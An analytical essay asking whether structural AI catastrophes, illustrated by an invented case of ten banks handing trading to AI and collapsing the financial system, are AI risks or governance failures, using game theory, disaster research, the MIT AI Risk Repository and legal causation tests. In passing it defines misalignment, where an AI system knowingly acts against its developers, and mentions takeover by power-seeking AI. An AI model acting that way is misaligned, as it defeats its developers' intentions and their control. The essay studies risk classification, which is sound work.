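# Are structural AI catastrophes AI risks or failures of governance?

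## What structural AI catastrophes are and why their classification is disputed

A structural AI catastrophe is a very large disaster, in a world that has adopted AI, caused mainly by interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. It can happen without anyone using AI to do harm or any AI system defying its makers. People hand decisions to AI because doing so gives them an advantage, their competitors follow, and the rules that might have stopped them arrive late or not at all. Examples in the literature include financial crashes, nuclear crises and gradual disempowerment, a hypothesised process in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them.

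Some writers count structural AI catastrophes among the risks of AI, alongside AI systems that turn against their owners and terrorists who use chatbots. Others consider them a familiar failure of governance, meaning the laws, norms, and public and private institutions that shape how AI is built and used.

### Ten banks

Suppose that ten banks, each in a different country, may hand their trading and their lending approvals to AI without human review. A bank that delegates gains 3, in whatever unit one likes, because it decides faster and pays fewer people. Up to five banks can do this safely. If six or more do it, the financial system collapses and every bank loses 10, including those that kept their human staff. The exact numbers hardly matter, so long as the gain is above zero and smaller than the loss. For any single bank, the outcomes look like this:

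| Other banks that delegate | This bank delegates | This bank holds out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | −7 | −10 |

If the other nine banks delegate, the collapse happens whatever the tenth does. The tenth ends up with 3 − 10 = −7 if it delegates and −10 if it doesn't, so it delegates. The same reasoning applies to every bank, so all ten delegating is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bank can do better by changing its choice alone. Yet each would have 0 if none had delegated. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice, given what the others do, leaves all of them worse off.

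Collapse isn't inevitable, though. If no bank delegates at first, each of the first five to do so gains 3 without harming anyone. A sixth would cause the collapse and end with −7 instead of 0, so it stays out, and none of the five wants to give up its 3. Exactly five banks delegating is therefore also stable, and it is the best outcome for the ten banks together, with a total of 15, compared with 0 if none delegates and −70 if all do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective-action problem, the damaging choice is better for whoever makes it regardless of what the others do, whereas here delegating is better for a bank except when exactly five others delegate.

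Which of the two outcomes the banks reach depends mostly on what each believes the others will do. Every bank would like to be one of the five, but the payoffs don't determine which five, and a bank can't always see how much its rivals have automated. If several move at once and the count jumps from four to seven, no bank has a reason to withdraw, because six would remain and it would suffer the collapse anyway and lose its gain of 3 as well. At exactly six, one withdrawal would still prevent the collapse, but meanwhile each of the four holdouts, expecting to lose 10, would rather join and lose 7.

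Each country has a supervisor that licenses and inspects its bank. Any five supervisors could prevent the collapse by banning unreviewed delegation in their own countries. None does, because each fears losing business to the others. A supervisor that acts alone costs its own bank 3, and the collapse still happens if the other nine banks delegate. The supervisors are in much the same position as their banks, and they have no authority above them to impose the ban.

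This exaggerates a worry that central bankers now voice in public. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, urged central banks to adapt fast and cooperate globally as AI agents, systems that act with little human direction, enter markets and payments. The Next Web reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) that the meltdown Breeden fears would come from agents all responding to the same signal in the same way at once, without any of them acting irrationally. Human review may not do much to prevent this. Seers (2026), covering the speech for Reuters, quoted Breeden's view that a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". In November, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US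 Federal Reserve, raised a related concern about traders who rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data.

Real banks and supervisors differ from those in the invented case. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, but that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, judges that most uses so far involve limited autonomy. The invented case also assumes that supervisors are passive, which is rather pessimistic. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, the British parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected the charge and told the committee that it was running simulations, would test for herding by AI agents and was working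 with its counterparts abroad, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank's own Financial Policy Committee still expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most discussions of AI risk divided the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with AI, such as fraud using a cloned voice. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Safety researchers have since given much of their attention to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. In *An Approach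 to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind add that a misaligned system does this knowingly, in a broad sense of "know". They classify harm that the system could not foresee separately, as mistakes.

The ten banks are not a case of misuse, because every bank wants its 3 and none wants a collapse in which all of them lose. They are not a case of misalignment either, since each system trades and approves loans as its maker and owner wished. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a paper on groups of interacting AI agents, makes the general point that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective dynamics.

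"Accident" comes closest, because nobody intended the collapse. But an accident in this sense needs an AI system that departed from what someone intended for it, and none of the ten did. Even if the ten are counted as one large system, which certainly misbehaved, nobody designed that system as a whole, so there was no intention for it to depart from and no engineer who could have been more careful. The word also fits poorly when people saw the harm coming. In the comments under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, one reader pointed to lawyers' finer scale, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence down to true accident. A banker who delegates knowing that eight others already have falls above true accident on that scale.

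### The structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Because the causes often reach much further back, they proposed adding a structural perspective, where "structure" means the environment and incentives under which people make decisions.

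Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an illustration. On a prominent reading of its origins, Europe's railways helped to bring it about. Interlocking timetables meant that an army had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pressed governments into hasty decisions in a crisis where many of them thought they were defending themselves. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If this reading is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended, with nobody misusing them. Yet few people would call the war a railway disaster, which begins to show why such harms are hard to classify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also compare them to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Similarly, when all ten banks have delegated, removing whichever one was sixth to do so still leaves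 nine that have.

The structural perspective covers both how AI changes structure and how structure shapes AI. An example of the first is AI's possible effect on nuclear deterrence. A state's nuclear deterrent depends on a second-strike capability, the power to retaliate after an attack, and better data analysis might let a rival find the missiles and submarines that provide it. A government that feared this would have reason to strike early in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI.

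Structure can also change how people use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give two examples. Engineers under competitive pressure had switched off an emergency brake in an Uber test car before its fatal crash in 2018. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would probably take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve such pressure, though regulators often lack money and skill. No overarching authority can relieve it between countries. In the example of the ten banks, AI and structure affected each other. AI created the gain of 3 and the threshold at six, and competition under ten separate supervisors then drove the banks across that threshold.

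Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, turned this idea into something closer to a test. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented merely by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. When all ten banks delegate, the collapse easily meets this definition. If one bank changed its decision, the other nine would still delegate, and it would take five banks withdrawing to avert the collapse. Realigning one system would achieve nothing because it was already aligned, and tightening the controls on one system would at most have the same effect as one bank withdrawing.

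The test gives odd results in borderline cases. If exactly six banks had delegated, any one of them could have prevented the collapse by not delegating, so the same collapse, from the same motives, would no longer count as structural. The result also depends on what counts as one system or one person. If all ten banks rented the same model from one supplier, a change to that model might be enough to prevent the collapse. Barr's worry about a small group of models suggests that real markets lie somewhere between one system and ten. Similarly, if a single international supervisor had the power to forbid the banks to delegate and its director declined to use it, that one person could have prevented the collapse by deciding differently. The AI is the same in that case, so whether the harm counts as structural can depend on which institutions exist.

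Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks more loosely, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause acts slowly enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. This description fits gradual disempowerment well, but it fits the bank example only if the cause is the years of adoption rather than the afternoon of the crash, so the counterfactual wording is the better guide here.

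Neither wording fully separates structural risks from other risks, and Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* goes further and treats structure mainly as a perspective that people can apply to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post still allows people to group together risks that arise mostly from structural factors, provided they accept that the category has vague boundaries. Structural AI catastrophes are one such category.

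### Two labels and what hangs on them

Much current practice classifies structural AI catastrophes as AI risks. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the systemic risks include concentration of power and the gradual build-up of institutional dependence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also has a heading for multi-agent risks, though it includes a remark that these are "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own.

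The second label is "governance failure", meaning harm that occurs because governance did not do what it feasibly could and should have done. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that systemic harms such as rising inequality and democratic backsliding arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, and that AI amplifies existing social instabilities. They still use the term "AI risks" when listing these harms, so the term does not reliably show which side of the dispute a writer takes.

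*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes a distinction close to the one in dispute. It separates AI risks with structural causes from "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, where the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI, as in the nuclear example. The ten banks belong in the first category because AI systems make the fatal trades. But if the banks had stopped checking their borrowers' income instead of delegating to AI, every figure in the table could be the same, and the supervisors could be just as idle. Anyone who finds that comparison persuasive will lean towards calling the case a failure of governance. The two definitions are compatible, since a harm can come from a technology and also be one that regulators should have prevented, and much of the argument is over which description should come first.

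People dispute the classification because they think responsibility, remedies and priorities depend on it. A family that lost its savings in the collapse would want to know whether to blame the banks, the companies that built the AI or the supervisors, and each label suggests a different answer. The word "structural" suggests an answer too. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post, Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, wrote that the word suggests a problem in the structure with no specific person or organisation in the wrong.

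The worry about remedies is that a label will assign the problem to the wrong people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that people who focus on misuse and accidents tend to propose ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. None of these would have moved the ten banks back to five, because that required a rule binding several of them at once. Shah and colleagues agree that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, and they left these risks out of their safety plan for that reason. That is defensible for a developer, but it leaves open who will address them.

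The classification affects priorities because governments, laboratories and funders divide money and attention by category. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that if AI is a normal technology, systemic harms become far more important than catastrophic misalignment. They want policymakers to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks, and to reject attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. Classifying systemic harms as AI risks may mean that work on them competes with work on misalignment for the same budget, while classifying them as governance failures may leave them to officials who know little about AI.

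The probability of such disasters is a separate question from how to classify them. Two people could agree that there is a one-in-twenty chance of six or more banks delegating within ten years, agree on every number in the table, and still classify the collapse differently. People's views on probability and severity do tend to correlate with the label they choose. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, think systemic harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. But a reader could reject that forecast and still accept their account of where the harms come from.

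## When a disaster counts as a risk from a technology

### Four meanings of "risk"

People who agree on every fact about the ten banks can still disagree about whether the collapse is an AI risk, partly because "risk" has several meanings. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four, which can overlap. A risk can be an unwanted event that may happen, as when someone calls a takeover by power-seeking AI a risk to humanity. It can be a cause of such an event, such as insufficient testing. It can be a probability, such as a 5% chance that a language model answers a question wrongly. Or it can be the expected harm, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the damage it would do. In the paper's example, a medical chatbot gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations, and each error leads to an average of $500,000 in liability claims, so the risk is $5,000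 per consultation.

The two numerical meanings of "risk" cause little trouble here, because the odds and the cost of a collapse stay the same whatever anyone calls it. The trouble comes when one person uses "risk" to mean an event and another uses it to mean a cause. Someone who calls the collapse an AI risk may mean only that it is an unwanted event in which AI plays a large part. A listener who thinks of risks as causes will take this to mean that AI brings about the collapse, and may reply that the real risk was the idle supervisors. Both can be right, because the collapse is an unwanted event and AI trading and idle supervision are both among its causes.

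Official definitions are too broad to settle the dispute. ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that Kasirzadeh quotes, defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which fits either speaker's use of the word. Some of the dispute disappears once people say which meaning they intend, but two people who both use "risk" for causes can still disagree about whether to call AI or bad supervision the risk.

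### Earthquakes and famines

Disaster researchers have argued about a similar question for half a century. In 1976, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters* in *Nature*. They observed that disasters had become more frequent and deadlier over the previous decades, most of all in poor countries, although nothing suggested that the earth or the climate had become more violent to match. They argued that people must have become more vulnerable.

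Researchers now usually break a disaster down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of possible harm, exposure is the people and things it could harm, and vulnerability is how easily they are harmed. In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking ground, the exposure is the people and buildings in the area, and the vulnerability is how easily the buildings collapse. According to *Natural Disasters Are Less Natural Than You Think*, an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, the structures people build kill them in an earthquake, not the shaking.

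Two earthquakes in early 2010 support this fairly well. In January, one of magnitude 7.0 killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti by most estimates. In February, one of magnitude 8.8, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed about 500 people in Chile. Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades, while Haiti had no national code. The codes don't quite explain the whole difference, because the Haitian earthquake was shallow and struck close to a crowded capital, so exposure differed as well as vulnerability. Exposure and vulnerability can also differ within one city. People in Guatemala City called a 1976 earthquake a "class quake" because most of the homes it destroyed there belonged to poor Mayan squatters on steep waste land.

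Some people in the field think we should stop using the phrase "natural disaster". PreventionWeb's *Stop writing about Natural Disasters* argues that hazards are natural but disasters are not, and that the phrase wrongly suggests people can do nothing to prevent them. This is probably the closest parallel to the view that people should call structural AI catastrophes governance failures. The argument is a good reason to drop the word "natural", but a much weaker reason to stop calling something an earthquake disaster. The Haiti disaster was an earthquake disaster and also a failure to build safely, and the engineers who write building codes describe their work as reducing earthquake risk. A harm can be a risk of the thing that set it off even if better rules would have prevented it.

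Famines are harder to name after a hazard. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen estimated that the Bengal famine of 1943 killed about three million people. Sen calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime inflation had raised the price of rice much faster than the wages of rural labourers, so they couldn't afford the food that was available. On Sen's account, famines happen when people lose their entitlement to food, meaning their ability to grow it, earn it, trade for it or receive it from the state.

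If Sen is right, "crop failure" is the wrong name for what happened in Bengal, because a normal harvest would have saved few of the people who died. Some economists, including Peter Bowbrick, reject Sen's harvest figures and think the shortage was large. Whoever is right, a disaster shouldn't be named after a supposed hazard if the evidence shows that the hazard contributed very little to it.

AI in the ten-bank case is more like the earthquake than the missing harvest. It makes the trades that cause the collapse, and it creates the gain that tempts the banks to delegate. The exposure is the savings that families keep in the ten banks. The vulnerability is a financial system that collapses when six banks delegate and in which nobody can impose a rule on all the banks.

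The comparison with earthquakes is imperfect, though, because no regulator could have stopped the ground from shaking. Building codes and evacuation plans could only reduce exposure or vulnerability. AI trading systems are in use because banks bought them and supervisors allowed it, and a ban on unreviewed delegation would have reduced the hazard itself. Those who prefer the governance label can argue that their case is stronger here than for earthquakes, since people made every part of the disaster. But lung disease is still a risk of asbestos, even though people mined it and put it in buildings, and governments took decades to ban it.

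### Existential risks and risk factors

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, apply this analysis to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. Their complaint is that research on these risks has concentrated on hazards spectacular enough to destroy humanity more or less by themselves. They prefer to write the risk as a product:

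Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and they describe exposure as the interface where the two meet. They treat risk as the product of all three. The formula is shorthand, since nobody has a unit for vulnerability, but it correctly implies that if any one of the three is zero, so is the risk. It also implies that a modest hazard can be enough if vulnerability is high. They argue that a minor shock could bring down a civilisation with sufficiently fragile institutions, which is close to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller AI harms might accumulate into a catastrophe. Liu and colleagues make an exception for a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that altered the region of space around the Earth, where vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter.

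Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some belong to being human, such as the need for food and air. Others arise through omission, negligence or intention, in roughly the legal sense of those words. The lack of an asteroid defence is an omission. Keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning is an intended vulnerability, because it strengthens deterrence but makes an accidental war more likely. The ten supervisors' failure to coordinate against a danger they know about would probably count as negligence, though Liu and colleagues admit that negligence and omission are hard to tell apart in institutions.

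Liu and colleagues want more work on law and governance, and they write that existential hazards become social phenomena "per definition" once we view them in terms of society's inability to withstand them. But if that is true by definition, it follows from the decision to look at vulnerability, so it isn't a reason to prefer the governance label. Someone who looks at the hazard instead will find a technological phenomenon just as easily.

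Liu and colleagues put AI under three different headings. Their tables list misaligned AI as an example of an intended vulnerability, and AI in general, alongside nuclear power, as an example of exposure. Elsewhere they name AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards. This is defensible, because a technology can threaten people, weaken their institutions and connect them to other dangers at once. AI surveillance, to take one of their examples, might help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents or a state locate its rival's nuclear weapons. But because AI fits under all three headings, the framework can't be used to decide which label to apply.

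The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has since used the same vocabulary for global catastrophes. According to *What could go wrong?*, a post on the blog Existential Crunch, the office's 2023 report selected ten of 302 hazards that could escalate into catastrophe when combined with corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures. So even people who stress that a hazard is only one part of a disaster may find it convenient to list disasters by hazard.

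In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described indirect dangers another way, by separating existential risks from existential risk factors. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, citing Ord's book, defines a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Public health has a similar distinction between heart disease, which kills people, and smoking, which makes heart disease more likely. Ord's best-known example is war between great powers. Such a war would not necessarily end humanity, but it could lead states to build and use weapons that would, and Ord thinks it may contribute at least as much existential risk as all natural risks combined.

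The contribution of a factor is the difference between the probability of catastrophe as things stand and what the probability would be if the factor were as low as possible:

Contribution of F = P(catastrophe | F as it is) − P(catastrophe | F at its minimum)

The same calculation works for disasters that don't threaten human existence. Suppose the ten banks have a 5% chance of collapse, which would fall to zero if they had no AI or if the supervisors imposed their ban. AI and idle supervision then each contribute five percentage points, for a total of ten, twice the entire risk. The contributions exceed the risk because each factor is necessary for the collapse, so removing either one removes all of the risk. It therefore makes no sense to ask which is responsible for the larger share.

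Perhaps structural catastrophes aren't AI risks, and AI is only a risk factor for them. This fits the nuclear case that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss, where the risk is war and AI makes it more likely. It fits the banks less well, because their AI systems make the trades that ruin everyone, and weak supervision looks more like the risk factor. The answer also depends on which risks are already listed. The AI entry in Ord's table of estimates is for unaligned AI, so it excludes a collapse caused by ten systems that did what their owners wanted. If the table had an entry for the failure of AI-run markets, the same collapse would be a risk in its own right.

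### Sorting by source, harm or remedy

Risks can be grouped by where they come from, what damage they do or what would prevent them. Earthquake disasters are named for their source and famines for the harm. "Vaccine-preventable disease" is a category based on a remedy, and it includes both measles, which is caused by a virus, and tetanus, which is caused by a bacterium. A disease can belong to more than one of these categories, as measles is both viral and vaccine-preventable.

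| Sorted by | Measles | The Haitian earthquake | The ten banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A virus | Movement of the earth's crust | AI, or competition between banks |
| Harm | Illness and death | Deaths in collapsed buildings | Financial crisis |
| Remedy | Vaccination | Building codes | A rule binding several banks |

If we sort disasters by harm, the collapse of the ten banks belongs with the crash of 1929 and the crisis of 2008, a grouping that ignores AI's role. If we sort by remedy, it belongs with tax havens and overfishing, which also call for several governments to act together. Only sorting by source makes AI central, and even then "source" might mean the technology or the competition that led banks to use it.

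"Governance failure" mostly classifies disasters by their remedy, as "vaccine-preventable" classifies diseases, but the "should" in its definition also implies blame. That blame needs a separate defence, because people sometimes accept a danger for decent reasons. Liu and colleagues mention New Orleans, where the US government spent billions on rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, knowing that the city would remain unsafe. They call that problematic from the standpoint of survival, but they don't condemn people who stay in dangerous places for the sake of history, identity or work. If New Orleans floods again, a different policy could have kept people out of danger, but whether the flood is a failure of governance will depend on whether it was wrong to let them return.

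None of the three methods is right for every purpose. A deposit insurer has to pay out no matter what caused the crash, so it has good reason to sort by harm. An engineer looking for faults in trading software will want to sort by source. Mistakes are more likely when someone uses a category for a purpose it wasn't made for, for example by assuming that the source of a disaster determines the remedy.

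### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest classification of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, *Patterns*, 2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Each "risk" is a category or subcategory from one of these documents, so many of the 1,725 describe the same danger in different words.

Following the Society for Risk Analysis, they define an AI risk very broadly, as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with" the development or deployment of AI. "Associated with" requires no particular causal connection, so the collapse of the ten banks easily qualifies. Under a matching definition for railways, the First World War would be a railway risk.

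Other catalogues use the word "risk" differently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and uses "risk source" for anything that can give rise to a risk. It describes its risk sources as analogous to the Repository's risks. This suggests that many of the Repository's entries are causes, which makes it less odd to find bad governance among them. Bad governance can also count as a risk source in the paper's terms, since a risk source can be something that people fail to do, or a weakness in a measure meant to manage another risk.

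Slattery and colleagues classified their entries by cause and by type of hazard or harm. For cause, they coded whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. They sorted hazards and harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Among the entries with enough detail to code for cause, AI was the cause in 42% and humans in 38%, and the remaining fifth were mixed or unclear.

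The coders recorded how each document presented a risk, whether or not the document was right, and didn't try to assess how likely or severe the risks were, so these percentages don't show where the danger lies. The totals also depend on how finely authors divide a subject. Toxic content, such as hate speech from a chatbot, makes up 8% of all entries, and 84% of those have AI as the cause. Competitive dynamics make up 1%. If the frameworks had said less about toxic content and more about arms races, they might well have named humans as the cause more often than AI.

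The ten banks could go under at least four of the subdomains, which differ sharply in their causing entity:

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Governance failure | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Multi-agent risks | 6% | 66% | 28% |

Coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each entry. The longer description of "loss of human agency" includes organisations that hand control to AI to stay competitive or reduce costs, which is what the banks do. But "multi-agent risks" would also be a reasonable choice, and it would put the collapse in a group of risks usually caused by AI, whereas "competitive dynamics" would put it in a group usually caused by humans. The multi-agent figures come from only five documents, so they are weak evidence.

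The scheme's history partly explains this. The coders began with a category called "cause" but dropped it because it was hard to say how far a cause extended. They replaced it with "actor", and then with "entity" after an expert objected that "actor" confused agents with tools, since people kill with guns but guns aren't actors. For a while the scheme also had an "environmental" code for risks without an intentional actor, the closest it came to a structural cause. When the team later cut each category to three options, only "human", "AI" and "other" remained. A coder who thinks that competition under weak rules caused a disaster must now code it as "human" or "other".

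Slattery and colleagues concede that the split between humans and AI is a simplification. They say many risks emerge from interactions between the two, and that the frameworks they reviewed rarely had a theory of those interactions. They still suggest that regulators could use the split to design interventions, with training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for those that come from AI. This would be poor advice for the ten banks. The bankers already understand their situation, so training would change nothing, and a technical standard would help only if it limited delegation in at least five banks at once.

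"Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" both belong to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm. Of the 74 documents, 21% mention the first and 27% the second. Neither is a harm in the way that unemployment or pollution is, and the definition of governance failure is slightly circular, because it makes the inability to manage AI risks an AI risk itself. Including governance failure is sensible if a risk is a cause, but anyone who counts possible disasters this way will count some of them twice.

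The Repository's use of "governance failure" is also broader than the sense in dispute here. Slattery and colleagues describe unclear liability, legislation that lags behind the technology, and developers who know far more about their systems than regulators do. A government could face all of these problems even if it had done everything it feasibly could.

They discarded 87 entries that didn't fit their definition of risk, and give the example of one called "Governance - Regulation". They excluded it because the taxonomy it came from hadn't explained how regulation was itself a risk, not because they considered governance to be outside AI risk. An entry about regulators who lack the knowledge to write useful rules would presumably have gone under governance failure.

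The largest catalogue in the field treats structural problems and failures of governance as AI risks. This is decent evidence of how people use the term. Many people who write lists of AI risks include weak regulation, so it is hard to maintain that a harm stops being an AI risk once someone shows that regulators should have prevented it. But the catalogue is weak evidence about which label is better, because Slattery and colleagues compiled it by searching for frameworks about AI and risk, and nearly everything they found was already labelled that way. A similar search for failures of financial regulation could have found the same bank collapse under that label instead.

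The definition is also too broad. A builder who falls off a ladder at a new data centre has suffered an unfortunate occurrence associated with the development of AI, but hardly anyone would call the fall an AI risk, because it would have been the same at a warehouse. The collapse of the ten banks does depend on what AI can do. Whether it depends on AI enough to be called an AI risk is a question about causes, the category that the Repository's coders abandoned.

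## How one cause is singled out from many

### Would it have happened anyway?

Courts usually begin with the but-for test when deciding whether one thing caused another. Under this test, a factor is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In Robertson's (2009) description, the court first identifies the injury and what the defendant did wrong. It then imagines that the defendant had behaved just well enough not to be negligent, with everything else unchanged, and asks whether the injury would probably still have happened.

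Suppose all ten banks have delegated and the financial system has collapsed. No single bank's decision was a but-for cause, since the other nine would still have delegated, and neither was the inaction of any one of the ten supervisors. But AI was a but-for cause, at least if the banks would have found nothing else to delegate to, and so was the absence of an enforced cap of five.

Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk already comes close to saying that no single party is a but-for cause, so finding that no single bank was one tells us little new. If one bank had been a but-for cause, the collapse wouldn't have counted as structural.

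Like that definition, the test gives an odd result near the threshold. If exactly six banks delegate, each is a but-for cause, but if a seventh joins them, none of the seven is, even though there is now more delegation.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* begins with a real siege in London, in which three police marksmen shot dead a barrister who had aimed a gun at the police. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him. No single wound was a but-for cause of his death, yet the shooting clearly killed him. The inquest ruled that the shots were lawful, but the jury criticised how the police had handled the siege, including their failure to consider letting his wife or a close friend speak to him. People who call the bank collapse a governance failure similarly shift attention from the last acts before the harm to the organisation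 behind them.

One way to fix the but-for test is to apply it to groups. Any five of the ten banks are together a but-for cause, because only five delegating banks would remain without them. But there are 252 such groups, and the test gives no reason to single out one of them.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Many legal scholars prefer the NESS test, which the American lawyer Richard Wright set out in 1985. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright built on a largely identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, a factor is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it.

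In the example of the ten banks, any six delegations are enough for a collapse when combined with AI systems that work as designed, the absence of a cap, and a financial system that fails when six banks delegate. Without one of those six delegations, the set is no longer sufficient. That delegation is therefore a cause, even though four other banks also delegated. Since every bank belongs to some group of six, all ten delegations are causes.

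There are 210 ways to choose six banks out of ten. Each bank appears in 126 of the resulting sets, while AI and the missing cap appear in all 210. It seems fair to conclude that AI and the missing cap matter more than any single bank, but the counts give no reason to rank either of the two above the other.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars considered Wright's account an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, describes general acceptance of his test among academics and growing acceptance among courts that know of it, though he is not a neutral source. Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects to a related idea of "causal sets" in the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Weigand worries that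 courts will find causation where a defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the injury nor sufficient for it.

Each of the ten banks fits that description. Its delegation could not have brought down the financial system alone, and its restraint would not have saved it. But anyone who concludes that no bank was a cause has to explain how ten decisions that caused nothing added up to a collapse. That is a worse problem than finding too many causes. Weigand's worry is also less serious once we separate causation from legal responsibility, as Wright does, because a bank can be one of the causes without owing anybody compensation.

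The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a harm among its causes. If the conditions for the collapse fall into place one at a time, each condition's share is the fraction of possible orders in which its arrival makes the set sufficient for the collapse. If only the banks count as contributors, each gets a tenth. If AI and the missing cap count too, each of those two gets about 34% and each bank about 3%. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give optimal incentives to injurers who act simultaneously, and leans towards the Shapley value. But the Shapley value can't settle whether to call the collapse an AI risk or a failure of governance, because two indispensable conditions always receive equal shares. The percentages also depend on how the conditions are counted, and would change if ten idle supervisors were counted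 instead of one missing cap.

### Causing by doing nothing

The missing cap is an omission, but an omission can still be a cause of the ten banks' collapse, just as people say that a plant died because nobody watered it. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, a 1957 chapter on how historians explain events, William Dray observes that historical causes are often failures to do what someone could have done. Both legal tests treat omissions in the same way as actions. To apply them here, we imagine the cap in place and ask whether the collapse still happens.

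But this counts far too many omissions as causes, because almost any event could have been prevented by a great many people. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, the philosopher James Woodward discusses an example from Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, in which plants die because Jack, the gardener responsible for them, doesn't water them. The plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but hardly anyone would say that the Queen killed them. Similarly, the banks would have survived if an electrician had cut the power to five of them before trading opened.

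On the usual view, an omission counts as a cause only if someone had reason to expect the missing act. Dray remarks that Hitler's failure to be struck by lightning on 31 August 1939 was not a cause of the Second World War. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) calls the difficulty of choosing among omissions the selection problem and tries to solve it by appealing to norms. On this approach, Jack's failure to water the plants caused their death and the Queen's did not, because only Jack was supposed to water them.

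On this answer, the supervisors' inaction is a cause only because they should have acted, so the fact that it is a cause can't be used as evidence that they should have acted. It is probably cleaner to say that the Queen's omission and Jack's are both causes in a thin sense, and to use norms to decide which one is worth mentioning. On that approach, the missing cap made a difference to the collapse whether or not anyone had a duty to impose it.

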